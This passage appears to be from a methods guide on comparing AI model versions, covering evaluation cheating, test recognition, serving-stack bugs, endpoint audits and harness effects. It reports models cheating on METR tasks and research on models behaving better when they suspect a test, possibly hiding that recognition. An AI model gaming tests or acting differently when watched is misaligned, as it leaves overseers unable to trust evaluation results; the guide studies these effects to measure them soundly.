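Each rule depends on an assumption about whether the model would have solved the task honestly, which nobody observed. Counting cheating as failure assumes it would not have, counting it as success assumes it would have, and leaving the attempts out assumes those tasks were like the others. Leaving them out also left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust, and relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

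When two versions are compared, a change in the cheating rate can matter as much as a change in ability. Suppose version A solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly and cheats on 2, while version B solves 45 honestly and cheats on 20. If cheating counts as failure, the score falls from 50% to 45%. If it counts as success, the score rises from 52% to 65%. If the evaluator excludes the tasks where the model cheated, the score rises from 51% to 56%. It is best to report the cheating rate separately and show the score under each rule. METR believes that the harness's prompts and the task's exact wording can influence how often a model cheats, so both have to stay the same across versions.

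### When the model recognizes a test

METR noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about the test environment, and warned that future models showing far fewer bad tendencies might only have learned to evade detection.

A safety score can improve in this way with no change in how the model treats real users. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request with probability $q_1$ when it recognizes a test and $q_0$ when it does not, and it recognizes a share $r$ of the test prompts. Its score is

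$$r\,q_1 + (1-r)\,q_0$$

With $q_1$ at 95% and $q_0$ at 80%, raising $r$ from 10% to 50% lifts the score from 81.5% to 87.5%, but users whose requests don't look like tests still get refusals 80% of the time. In the invented refusal test, recognition could instead make version B look worse. If B takes an odd question about household cleaners for a safety test and refuses it, B will seem more overcautious in the test than it is with users.

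Measuring $r$ is hard. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognizing a test, saying so in the written reasoning, and acting on it. Evaluators can easily count only the statements, so they may miss many cases where the model recognizes a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a pattern in the internal activity of six open models that separated benchmark questions from real chat messages better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies to an honesty test gave no sign that the model suspected it was being tested. How test-like the model's internal activity was barely predicted whether its reply would mention a test.

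Removing a model's statements about being tested does not necessarily remove the behavior. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add Python annotations called type hints more often when a task looked like a test. They then resampled one model's reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of a test. The model still used type hints 7 points more often in test-like tasks, and a smaller model kept a gap of 65 points. Because the researchers trained this habit deliberately, the result shows that a model can recognize a test without mentioning it, but not that this is common.

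Of the ways developers have looked for the problem, the simplest is to count how often a model mentions being tested. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 10% to 15% of behavioral audits in 2025, up from 1% to 3% for earlier models. A jump like that between two versions is a reason to investigate any improvement in the newer version's safety scores. Heidari and colleagues also cite a 2026 Anthropic report in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

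A developer can also intervene inside the model. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment from the Sonnet 4.5 system card, in which Anthropic suppressed internal features that had become more prominent during alignment training. When it suppressed one associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. This suggests that the model behaved well in the audits partly because it suspected it was being tested. The experiment does not show how the model behaves with real users, and the feature may do more than signal a test. Suppressing it could also worsen behavior by making the model less wary of suspicious content.

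Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI avoided artificial prompts by having the model rewrite the last reply in real ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, then grading the results. It did the same with GPT-5.5 so that faults in the procedure would affect both models. The estimated rate of prohibited sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and the rate of prohibited mental health responses fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. These were the only statistically significant changes, at a lenient 10% threshold with no correction for the number of categories. For GPT-5.5, where OpenAI could compare the simulation with actual use, the rates typically differed by a factor of 1.2. Real conversations give a model few reasons to suspect a test, but the sample covers only text chats from users who let OpenAI use their data.

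Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they say they are being tested. Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports a finding by Knecht and colleagues (2026) that saying so has little effect on what reasoning models do. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* describes a modest link in an open model. It compares replies to the same question that did and did not mention a test, because the questions that prompt such remarks are often ones the model would refuse anyway. Replies that mentioned a test were somewhat more likely to be refusals, and the gap broadly grew during the last stage of training, though it varied a lot. Even this comparison can't establish the cause, because a model that happens to read a request as more suspicious on one attempt may be more likely both to mention a test and to refuse.

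*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* notes that experiments altering models' internal representations of being tested have changed how often they comply with harmful requests. This is compatible with Knecht and colleagues' finding if a model's statement that it is being tested is mostly a by-product, and its unstated recognition of the test is what changes its behavior. If so, neither frequent mentions of a test nor their absence proves whether a score is inflated.

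Testing for the effect doesn't require access to the model's internals. Kaplan checked whether the behavior shifted more on the prompts that looked most like tests, and found it did not. A more direct method is to rewrite each request as an ordinary user might send it and give both wordings to both versions. If B's refusals rise by 9 points on the test-like wording and by 3 on the ordinary one, the 3-point rise is the better estimate of the change users will see.

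### Which checks to run first

From cheapest to most expensive, the checks are:

1. Compare the records of the two runs, including the questions, the grader's version and prompt, the scoring rule, and the number of empty or failed replies.
2. Recalculate both scores on the unchanged questions with a single scoring rule. Read the replies whose outcome changed (70 in the running example) and look for cheating.
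3. Have the current grader score version A's saved replies and the anchor set, which takes a few hundred grader calls.
4. Run version A again on the current test, if the provider still offers it.
5. Write new questions and ordinary-sounding versions of the old ones, and run both models on them. This costs the most because people have to write and check the questions.

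## Confirming which model and serving stack answered

The evaluator has to confirm which model answered and whether the software running it was working normally, because even a sound test can measure the wrong system. A routing fault that sent a tenth of the requests in version B's run to another model, which refused 72% of them, would have raised the measured refusal rate from 12% to 18% (0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 72), even if B itself refused exactly as often as A.

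### One name, several versions

On August 6, 2026, OpenAI put a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT. Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the July version under the same name. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's system card for the update, distinguishes the versions by month. Anyone who compared "GPT-5.6 Sol" in ChatGPT and Codex that August was comparing different model versions as well as different products.

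GPT-5.5 Instant changed twice under the same name before the new version replaced it, so a score for it is hard to interpret without a date. On a set of difficult prompts involving gore, 60% of the launch version's replies were acceptable under OpenAI's policy. That rose to 80% after an update in May and 83% after another in June. OpenAI ran these tests without its external filters, so a change in the filters can't explain the rise.

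An alias can hide a much larger change, such as the reversal in ChatGPT-5's behavior mentioned earlier. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) studied whether chatbots encourage delusional and conspiratorial thinking. In early October 2025, they tested "gpt-5-chat-latest," an alias that OpenAI offers for testing the model behind ChatGPT. Kimi K2, another model, played a troubled user in 14 conversations of 20 turns each, and a fixed snapshot of GPT-5 graded the replies. The researchers compared their results with those from an existing benchmark, Spiral-Bench, which had tested the same alias in mid-August. Harmful behaviors such as treating a delusion as true outweighed helpful ones such as pushing back by about ten to one in August, but by October the helpful behaviors outweighed the harmful ones by a similar factor.

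A change in the simulated user or the grader is unlikely to explain the difference, because GPT-4o scored about the same in both months. OpenAI had probably pointed the alias at a new snapshot or changed something around the model, but the comparison can't show which.

A model can behave differently in a chat app than through the API. GPT-4o referred the user to outside help 40 times as often in the app as through the API, although OpenAI presents the two as the same model. Extra layers in the app may explain the difference. For example, OpenAI routes some sensitive ChatGPT conversations to a reasoning model, and Kirgis and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot test this automatically at scale. Claims about the app must therefore be based on tests in the app.

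The clearest record of silent changes comes from a study of something else. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, asked five chatbot configurations the same questions twice a day for 30 days, from September 13 to October 12, 2026. The chatbots scored the long-term effects of 40 actions by US presidents and 15 imagined reforms, and gave a confidence level and a short comment for each. On day 15, the interface of Mistral's chatbot renamed its incognito mode "Temporary chat," and a day later a separate option called Think disappeared. The answers had changed too:

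| Mistral's average | Days 1–14 | Days 15–30 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of comments on actions, in characters | 30.8 | 89.5 |
| Length of comments on reforms, in characters | 22.6 | 86.5 |
| Size of scores on actions, ignoring the sign (0 to 5) | 3.20 | 2.50 |
| Scores on reforms (1 to 5) | 3.80 | 3.16 |
| Confidence about actions (1 to 5) | 4.05 | 2.92 |

Mistral had moved the account to a new version of its product. The old Think mode ran on Mistral's Magistral reasoning models, but the company does not say which model runs the new one. The cause could be a new model, a new prompt, a new way of running the model, or a combination. The daily record at least shows that the change happened in one step on a known date. Someone who tested only in mid-September and mid-October could have mistaken it for a gradual drift toward caution.

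Vasilyev found two more changes, both in Claude models. On six days in September, Claude Sonnet 5 gave August 2026 as the end of its training data instead of January 2026. On those days its comments were 16% longer and it rated the reforms as less beneficial. Vasilyev's statistical test shuffled the days as if they were independent, which they may not be, so its very small p-values probably overstate the evidence. Better evidence is that on one day in the middle of this period, Sonnet gave the January date again and its comments returned to their usual length.

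Claude Opus 5's behavior changed without any such clue. On five days in the week before its successor came out, it judged 8% to 14% of the presidential actions, depending on the effort setting, to have no material long-run effect, compared with at most 2.5% on other days. It still gave the same training cutoff date, and its comments stayed about the same length. Vasilyev chose the five days after seeing the data, but comparing all the days before the successor's release with all the days after it also showed significant differences on 11 of 12 measures. Asking a model about itself is an easy check, but getting the same answer every day does not prove that the same system is running.

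### How serving optimizations change the output

Providers use many shortcuts to run a model faster or on fewer chips. Some, such as batching requests together, would leave every token's probability unchanged if the arithmetic were perfect, so they alter replies only through rounding. Others give up some accuracy by design.

*Speculative decoding* is exact in theory. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the full model checks them all at once, which is faster than writing them one at a time. Suppose the full model gives token $x$ the probability $p(x)$ and the draft model gives it $q(x)$. The software accepts a proposed $x$ with probability $\min(1, p(x)/q(x))$. If it rejects the proposal, it draws a replacement, choosing each token in proportion to $\max(0, p(x)-q(x))$. The probability of a rejection is the sum of these excesses over all tokens, so the overall probability of producing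 $x$ is

$$q(x)\min\left(1,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right) + \max\left(0,\,p(x)-q(x)\right) = p(x)$$

A poor draft model makes the system slower but does not change what it is likely to write.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, tested speculative decoding by using a model as its own draft model. The software should have accepted every token, but it rejected 0.7% of them because checking several tokens together changes the order of addition, which changes the rounding. The guarantee also depends on correct code, and the test exposed two bugs in Kaplan's own software. Some developers have proposed looser rules that accept more of the draft to gain speed, but those rules are not exact even in theory.

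*Quantization*, which stores numbers at lower precision, is never exact. Kaplan's unmodified models used 16 bits for each weight. With 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 values before rescaling, and with 3 bits only eight. This shifts every token's score but may not make the replies worse. Kaplan had Claude Sonnet 5 rate replies to 220 prompts on a seven-point scale, with an equivalence margin of 0.3 points. At 4 bits, a small Qwen model and a small Llama model were both equivalent to the originals. At 3 bits, Qwen's rating fell by 0.7 points and Llama's by 1.8.

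The damage varied by task. At 3 bits, Qwen lost about 0.5 points on English prose, 0.9 on Chinese prose and 1.1 on hard mathematics and programming problems. With *early exit*, which skips the model's later layers, Qwen solved only 6 of 27 hard mathematics problems, down from 19, but lost only 0.7 points on English prose. After a change like this, a user who mostly chats might notice little while a programmer complains, and both could be right. Kaplan tested only one 3-bit method on two small models, and larger models tolerate low precision better.

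Providers can also compress the model's memory of the context, the saved intermediate results that engineers call the *KV cache*. In long conversations, it can take up a great deal of space. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports how storing this cache with fewer bits affected refusals of 320 harmful requests. These are some of the results:

| Model and bits per cached number | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after | Share of earlier refusals that became compliance |
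|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 4 bits | 72.8% | 73.1% | 0.4% |
| Mistral 7B, 4 bits | 35.6% | 33.4% | 20.2% |
| DeepSeek 7B, 3 bits | 51.9% | 32.8% | 56.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 3 bits | 65.3% | 76.6% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 2 bits | 65.3% | 34.7% | 72.2% |

Mistral's refusal rate barely changed, but the percentages imply that it complied with 23 of the 114 requests it had refused before and refused 16 others it had complied with. Llama's refusal rate rose 11 percentage points at 3 bits. If a provider had made that change, users might well have blamed new safety training, although the weights were the same. A grader may also count some garbled replies as refusals, so the replies are worth reading. *Silent Alarm* (2026) reports that compressing the weights can also push refusals in either direction.

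As with the eight-bit Llama model described earlier, the average can stay stable while many answers change, though some of the changes are ordinary noise. In Kaplan's tests at ordinary sampling settings, the unmodified Qwen model gave different answers across runs on 9 of 40 hard problems, while the 4-bit version's answers differed from the unmodified model's on only 5. For reasoning models, even changes that are lossless in theory can move accuracy by up to 9%, according to earlier work that Kübler and colleagues cite.

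Token ranking and request routing are two more parts of the serving stack that can go wrong, and both did at Anthropic in the same month. Before picking a token, the software usually ranks the candidates and discards the least likely ones. An exact ranking can be slow when a model is spread over many chips, so some providers have used an approximate one that should make mistakes only among unlikely tokens. Request routing chooses the server for each request, which makes no difference as long as all the servers run the model equally well.

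### Anthropic's three bugs in 2025

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers were getting worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced the decline to three bugs in the serving stack that were active at overlapping times. Some users had suspected that Anthropic was throttling the model or had quietly replaced it, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Anthropic was running Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and selling access through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI.

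| Bug | Dates on Anthropic's API | Models | Amazon and Google platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | From August 5; fix began September 4 | Sonnet 4 | At most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock; under 0.0004% of requests on Vertex AI |
| Unlikely tokens got high probabilities | August 25 to September 2 | Sonnet 4; also Opus 4 and 4.1 until August 28 | Unaffected |
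| The software ranked tokens wrongly | From August 25 or 26 (Anthropic gives both); fixes on September 4 and 12 | Haiku 3.5; probably Opus 3 and possibly Sonnet 4 | Unaffected |

The first bug sent some ordinary requests to servers Anthropic had set up for a coming version of Sonnet 4 with a much longer context. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine load-balancing change sent many more requests to those servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of people who used Claude Code while the bug was active had at least one message go to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people got one bad reply after another while others saw nothing wrong.

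The second bug came from a faulty setting on Anthropic's TPU servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English reply might contain Thai or Chinese characters, or a program an obvious syntax error. Anthropic reverted the setting on September 2 and added a check for unexpected characters to its release process.

The third bug was the hardest to find, and an earlier workaround had been hiding it. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature zero. The model calculated probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the code for the chip, had converted some steps to 32 bits. Different steps could then rank different tokens as the most likely, which could cause the top token to be dropped. Engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed the precision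 problem itself and removed the workaround, thinking it was no longer needed. Removing it exposed the third bug, a separate fault in the approximate ranking, which sometimes gave completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

According to Anthropic, this fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Engineers first saw the problem in Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on September 4. They later noticed that complaints about Opus 3 fit the same pattern, and reversed the change for that model on September 12. They could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution. They also wrote a short program that reproduced the fault but gave correct results on ordinary processors, and sent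 it to the compiler's developers at Google. Finally, they switched to exact ranking, which is slightly slower.

Anthropic's public explanation was incomplete for a while. On September 9, its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), reported two resolved bugs and a continuing investigation into Opus 4.1. Three days later, Anthropic added Opus 3 to the models affected by the second bug.

Anthropic's tests missed all this partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the final answer may still be right. Problems are also harder to detect in an average score when they affect few requests. If misrouted requests had scored 50 points lower than normal, the average would have fallen by only 0.4 points while 0.8% of requests were affected. In the worst hour it would have fallen by 8 points, but only tests run during that hour would have shown the drop. The company also acknowledged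 that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations and had not immediately connected the surge of complaints on August 29 with that day's traffic change. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, which made it harder to find failing examples.

Anthropic promised to develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on the systems that serve users. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who thought this didn't address the main problem, which was that the company apparently lacked basic automated tests of its code. He is probably right about the ranking bug, because a test that compares the approximate ranking with an exact one needs no language model and has almost no noise, though it would have to cover the batch sizes that triggered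 the fault.

The company also stated that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. Outsiders can't confirm so broad a statement, but they could have checked part of the explanation at the time. Two of the bugs affected only Anthropic's own API, so outsiders could have run the same snapshot there and on Bedrock on the same days. That would have compared nearly the same weights on two serving stacks, and a difference in the results would have suggested that the serving stack was the cause rather than new training.

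### Testing an endpoint from outside

Comparing hosts is easier when the weights are public. An evaluator can then run a reference copy and check whether a company's *endpoint*, the address where it serves the model, produces the same distribution of replies. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test. They collect several replies to each prompt from the reference copy ($P$) and from the endpoint ($Q$), and measure how similar the replies are within each sample and between the two:

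$$\text{MMD} = \bar k_{PP} + \bar k_{QQ} - 2\,\bar k_{PQ}$$

MMD stands for *maximum mean discrepancy*. Here $k$ counts the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token, and each bar denotes an average over pairs of replies. Suppose each reply is a single word, and the reference returns "yes" 90% of the time and the endpoint 60%. Two reference replies then match 82% of the time, two endpoint replies match 52% of the time, and a reference reply matches an endpoint reply 58% of the time, so the MMD is 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18. If the two systems are identical, the expected MMD is zero. To find out how far the MMD can differ from zero by chance, the evaluator shuffles the replies between the two samples many times and recalculates it each time.

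With ten replies to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models that were compressed or whose text carried a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern). It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It detected light fine-tuning more than half the time, even when the model was fine-tuned on code and tested with Wikipedia passages.

The researchers then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in summer 2024, at less than a dollar per audit. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had released. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and one was about as far from the original Llama model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI. The researchers did not share the results with the company before publication.

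A failed test shows that the outputs differ, but not why, or whether they are worse. The host might have compressed the weights or implemented a sampling setting incorrectly. A pass doesn't prove that the model is the right one, either. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) tried a version of the test on smaller models and found that it detected quantization less than 20% of the time, in many cases no more often than it would raise a false alarm. The paper also found large distances between copies of the same model, even with a reputable host.

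The test is particularly weak when only some requests go to a different system. If a share $\pi$ of replies comes from another model, the expected MMD falls to $\pi^2$ times its value for a complete replacement. For Anthropic's routing bug, it would have been less than a ten-thousandth of that value in early August and about 2.6% of it in the worst hour. A small audit would almost certainly have missed the bug. Detecting faults like this requires many more requests or a search for unusual individual replies.

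Where an API provides token probabilities, they reveal smaller changes than replies do. If an update raises a token's probability from 0.60 to 0.61, an evaluator who sees only replies needs about 38,000 from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the change. Reading the probability directly reveals it within a few requests, if server noise is smaller than the change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that requests one token at a time and compares average log probabilities between dates. It can detect a single step of fine-tuning and costs about a thousandth as much as earlier methods, so an evaluator could run it every day. However, a change in probability doesn't show whether users would notice a difference.

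A dishonest host might recognize an audit and send only those requests to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore avoids specially constructed prompts. It ranks the endpoint's reply to each prompt among replies from a local copy of the genuine model. If the models match, every rank is equally likely, so ranks that cluster at one end reveal a difference. The test requires the model's weights, so it can't be used for most leading commercial models.

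For those models, a newer method needs only text replies. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models and could secretly substitute cheaper ones. When asked to pick a random number, color or letter, each model gives some answers more often than others, and the pattern differs between models. The researchers asked each of 16 models five such questions 1,000 times through trusted endpoints and stored the results. To audit a relay, they ask each question 50 times and compare the distribution of answers with the stored one. They tried all 240 ways of substituting one model for another and found strong evidence of a difference in nearly every case, including between models from the same family. For the four models whose costs they analyzed, the audit was correct more than 99.5% of the time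 and cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents.

These were complete swaps between different models, and a compressed copy of the right model would probably be harder to detect. The audit assumes that the official API is a trustworthy reference, so it can detect a swap by a relay but not a change the developer makes to its own model. An evaluator can adapt the audit to detect such changes by collecting answers from the official API on the day of the first test and repeating the questions at every later test. If version A's answers have shifted by the time it is compared with version B, the original baseline no longer describes the system running under A's name. The stored answers will also show whether the shift happened before or after a complaint, which a single pair of tests cannot show.

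For some models, a minor configuration change triggered the alarm even though the model was the same. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot distinguish a substitute model from a hidden system prompt, an added tool or a change in the serving stack.

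## Separating prompts, harness and settings from the weights

Even when the right model answers on working servers, the difference between versions A and B can come from the text and settings sent with each question. A developer who uses the API can rule most of this out by saving the complete request sent to A and sending it to B with only the model ID changed. The request should state every setting, because the provider fills in missing ones with defaults that can differ between models. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic set Claude Code's default reasoning effort to "xhigh" for Opus 4.7 and "high" for all other models. Anyone who then compared Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.7 at the defaults was also comparing two effort levels.

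### The text in front of the question

The model reads the system prompt, the tool definitions and the user's question as one long text. A tool definition gives the tool's name, purpose and inputs, and the model uses it to decide when to call the tool. Having a tool can change the answer to a question that doesn't seem to need one. In July 2025, the AI company xAI noticed that when people asked its Grok 4 model for its surname, the model searched the web because it has none. According to xAI's statement, quoted in Willison (2025), the search picked up a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler." Without a search tool, a model with the same weights could not have found the meme.

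A harness assembles this text automatically, so an update can reword a tool description without the evaluator noticing. The safest check is to record what the harness sends to each version and compare the recordings, as Huang did with the coding programs. Many harnesses also insert today's date. Zahran and colleagues found that the date alone can change some answers, so it is best to keep the date the same across runs.

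### Sampling settings

Temperature has a simple effect on the probabilities for a single token, but its effect on a refusal rate is less predictable. A temperature of $T$ raises each token's probability at $T=1$ to the power $1/T$ and divides by the sum of the results.

Suppose a reply to an alarming but harmless request can open in four ways, and the first token settles which:

| Opening | $T=0$ | $T=0.5$ | $T=1$ | $T=1.5$ |
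|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 100% | 72.5% | 50% | 41.3% |
| Answer with a warning | 0% | 18.1% | 25% | 26.0% |
| Ask why the user wants to know | 0% | 6.5% | 15% | 18.5% |
| Refuse | 0% | 2.9% | 10% | 14.1% |

At $T=0.5$ the power is 2, so the refusal's share is 0.10² divided by the sum of all four squares, or 0.01/0.345.

A higher temperature makes refusals more common here because refusing is the least likely opening. If refusing were the most likely opening, at 50%, a higher temperature would make it rarer. Most tests contain both kinds of request. With 400 requests of the first kind and 100 of the second, the overall refusal rate is 20.0% at temperature zero, 16.8% at 0.5, 18.0% at 1 and 19.6% at 1.5. An evaluator who ran version A at 0.5 and version B at 1.5 would measure a refusal rate almost 3 percentage points higher for B, even though the models are identical.

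*Top-p*, another common setting, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen total and discards the rest. With top-p at 0.9 and temperature at 1, the first three openings already reach 90%, so the model never refuses this request. At temperature 1.5 they reach only 86%, so it can still refuse. The evaluator has to hold both settings constant, but some providers don't let users set them for every model.

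Real models also respond unevenly to changes in temperature. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that compliance did not steadily rise or fall as the temperature rose, though consistency got worse. Across five runs of each prompt with different random seeds, between 5% and 12% of prompts, depending on the model, drew both refusals and compliance at temperature zero, compared with 12% to 24% at temperature 1. The grader caused some of the disagreement, including at least 9 of the 81 cases for a Qwen model at temperature zero. Such figures are comparable only when the number of runs is the same, because more runs give more chances to disagree. A request that a model refuses 10% of the time gives mixed results in 41% of five-run tests but only 18% of two-run tests.

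### What the model keeps between steps

In a task with many steps, the model can use information from earlier steps only if the harness sends it back. The harness may keep the model's earlier reasoning or discard it. When the transcript gets too long, the harness may drop the oldest part or summarize it, and developers call this summarizing *compaction*. These choices can affect behavior more than the difference between two generations of a model.

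The best-documented case concerns ARC-AGI-3, a set of two-dimensional puzzle games that come without instructions. Its maker, the ARC Prize foundation, scores models by how few actions they need compared with people. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8%. This low score puzzled OpenAI because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game.

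OpenAI's staff read some of the model's attempts and found two likely reasons in the official harness. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each step. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, so the model could no longer see its early moves.

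OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company kept the model's reasoning and used compaction, as it does in ChatGPT and Codex. The model also wrote a sixth as many tokens. The average human tester scored 48%, according to OpenAI.

The weights were the same in both runs, so the harness accounts for the gain. OpenAI does not report a score with only one setting turned on, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The company also had an interest in a higher score and used public games.

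ARC Prize's own tests of the next model, on games that are not fully public, are stronger evidence. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize ran both at every level of reasoning effort:

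| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the Standard harness, changing the effort level moved the score by as much as 45 points. With the adapter, it moved the score by about 3 points, at least partly because the scores were already close to the maximum. An evaluator who tested effort only with the adapter might conclude that it hardly matters. In the Standard harness, the model also did worse at low effort than with none. ARC Prize does not explain why.

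Effort labels are also hard to match across versions. Anthropic calibrates the levels for its own models, and "medium" may mean more thinking in one version than in the next. Comparing each version's scores and token counts at several levels is more informative than comparing two scores with the same label.

GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapter, as Faisal (2026) points out in *ARC Prize 2026*. It scored 70.3% on the Standard harness, according to the ARC Prize announcement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

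### The same harness or each model's best

ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which of these scores to use when comparing models. ARC Prize prefers a shared, minimal harness because it treats all companies alike, and because it thinks a truly general AI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI recommends testing with the settings it uses in its own products. It trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, so a harness that deletes that reasoning tests them under conditions that ChatGPT users never encounter.

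Both positions make sense, but they answer different questions. Let $B(v, h)$ be the score of version $v$ in harness $h$. A shared harness measures

$$B(\text{new}, h) - B(\text{old}, h)$$

which is the effect of the new model in that particular harness. Testing each version at its best measures

$$\max_h B(\text{new}, h) - \max_h B(\text{old}, h)$$

which is how much more a developer can get from the new model after setting up both well. The first is closer to what someone tracing a change to the weights wants to know. The second matters more to someone deciding whether to switch.

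The comparison that spread in the news changed both the model and the harness, so it couldn't show the effect of either alone. It set GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with the adapter against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet made this mistake in its own launch coverage. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%. The new model therefore accounts for about 55 of the 92 points between the two published scores, and giving it the adapter accounts for the other 37.

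No published pair of scores shows each model at its best on the same games. GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% comes from the public games, which seem to be easier for it, since it also scored higher on them in the official harness (13.3% against 7.8%). ARC Prize now promises to report results from both harnesses with clear labels, but it is still easy to compare the wrong scores. One ARC Prize overview lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00% and GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in the same column without naming the harness.

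An easy harness can also hide a change in the weights. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the adapter score rose only from 99.9% to 100% because it could hardly go higher. The Standard score rose by 7.6 points, which is better evidence of an improvement, though without repeated runs it is hard to say how much of that is noise.

A shared harness can still favor one version. If version B's training taught it to rely on its earlier reasoning and version A's did not, a harness that deletes this reasoning will hurt B more. Testing each model at its best instead makes the result depend on how much work people put into its harness. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness that logs every move in a file, so that the agent can look up its mistakes and plan from them. Few models get a harness built with that much attention, and it reports 99.95% with this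 one for Claude Opus 5, which ARC Prize's results list at 30.16%.

The shared set-up exaggerated the difference between two versions of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of the model's weights, and the model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Both runs had the model's thinking mode on. In that mode, the original repeated itself until it ran out of tokens on 93% of the problems, and the edited version did so on 33%. Thinking is off by default in this model, and an independent tester found that with it off, the original scored 44% to 52% at the same token limit.

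The edit changed the weights and reduced the looping. But calling it a sixfold gain in mathematics was wrong, because the model could already solve those problems with a different setting. In a Gemma model that rarely loops, the same kind of editing raised the score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

### Finding the line of a prompt that matters

If swapping the system prompt changes the behavior, the next step is to find out which part of it is responsible. In a *line-by-line ablation*, the evaluator runs the full prompt, then runs it again once for each line with only that line missing. The effect of line $\ell$ is

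$$B(\text{full prompt}) - B(\text{full prompt without } \ell)$$

with the model, questions and settings unchanged.

For a prompt of 40 lines and the invented set of 500 requests, this takes 41 runs and 20,500 replies. Each of the 40 comparisons is about as noisy as the null test, which had a standard error of about 1.65 points. After a Bonferroni correction, the comparisons would reliably find only lines that move the refusal rate by about 7 points or more.

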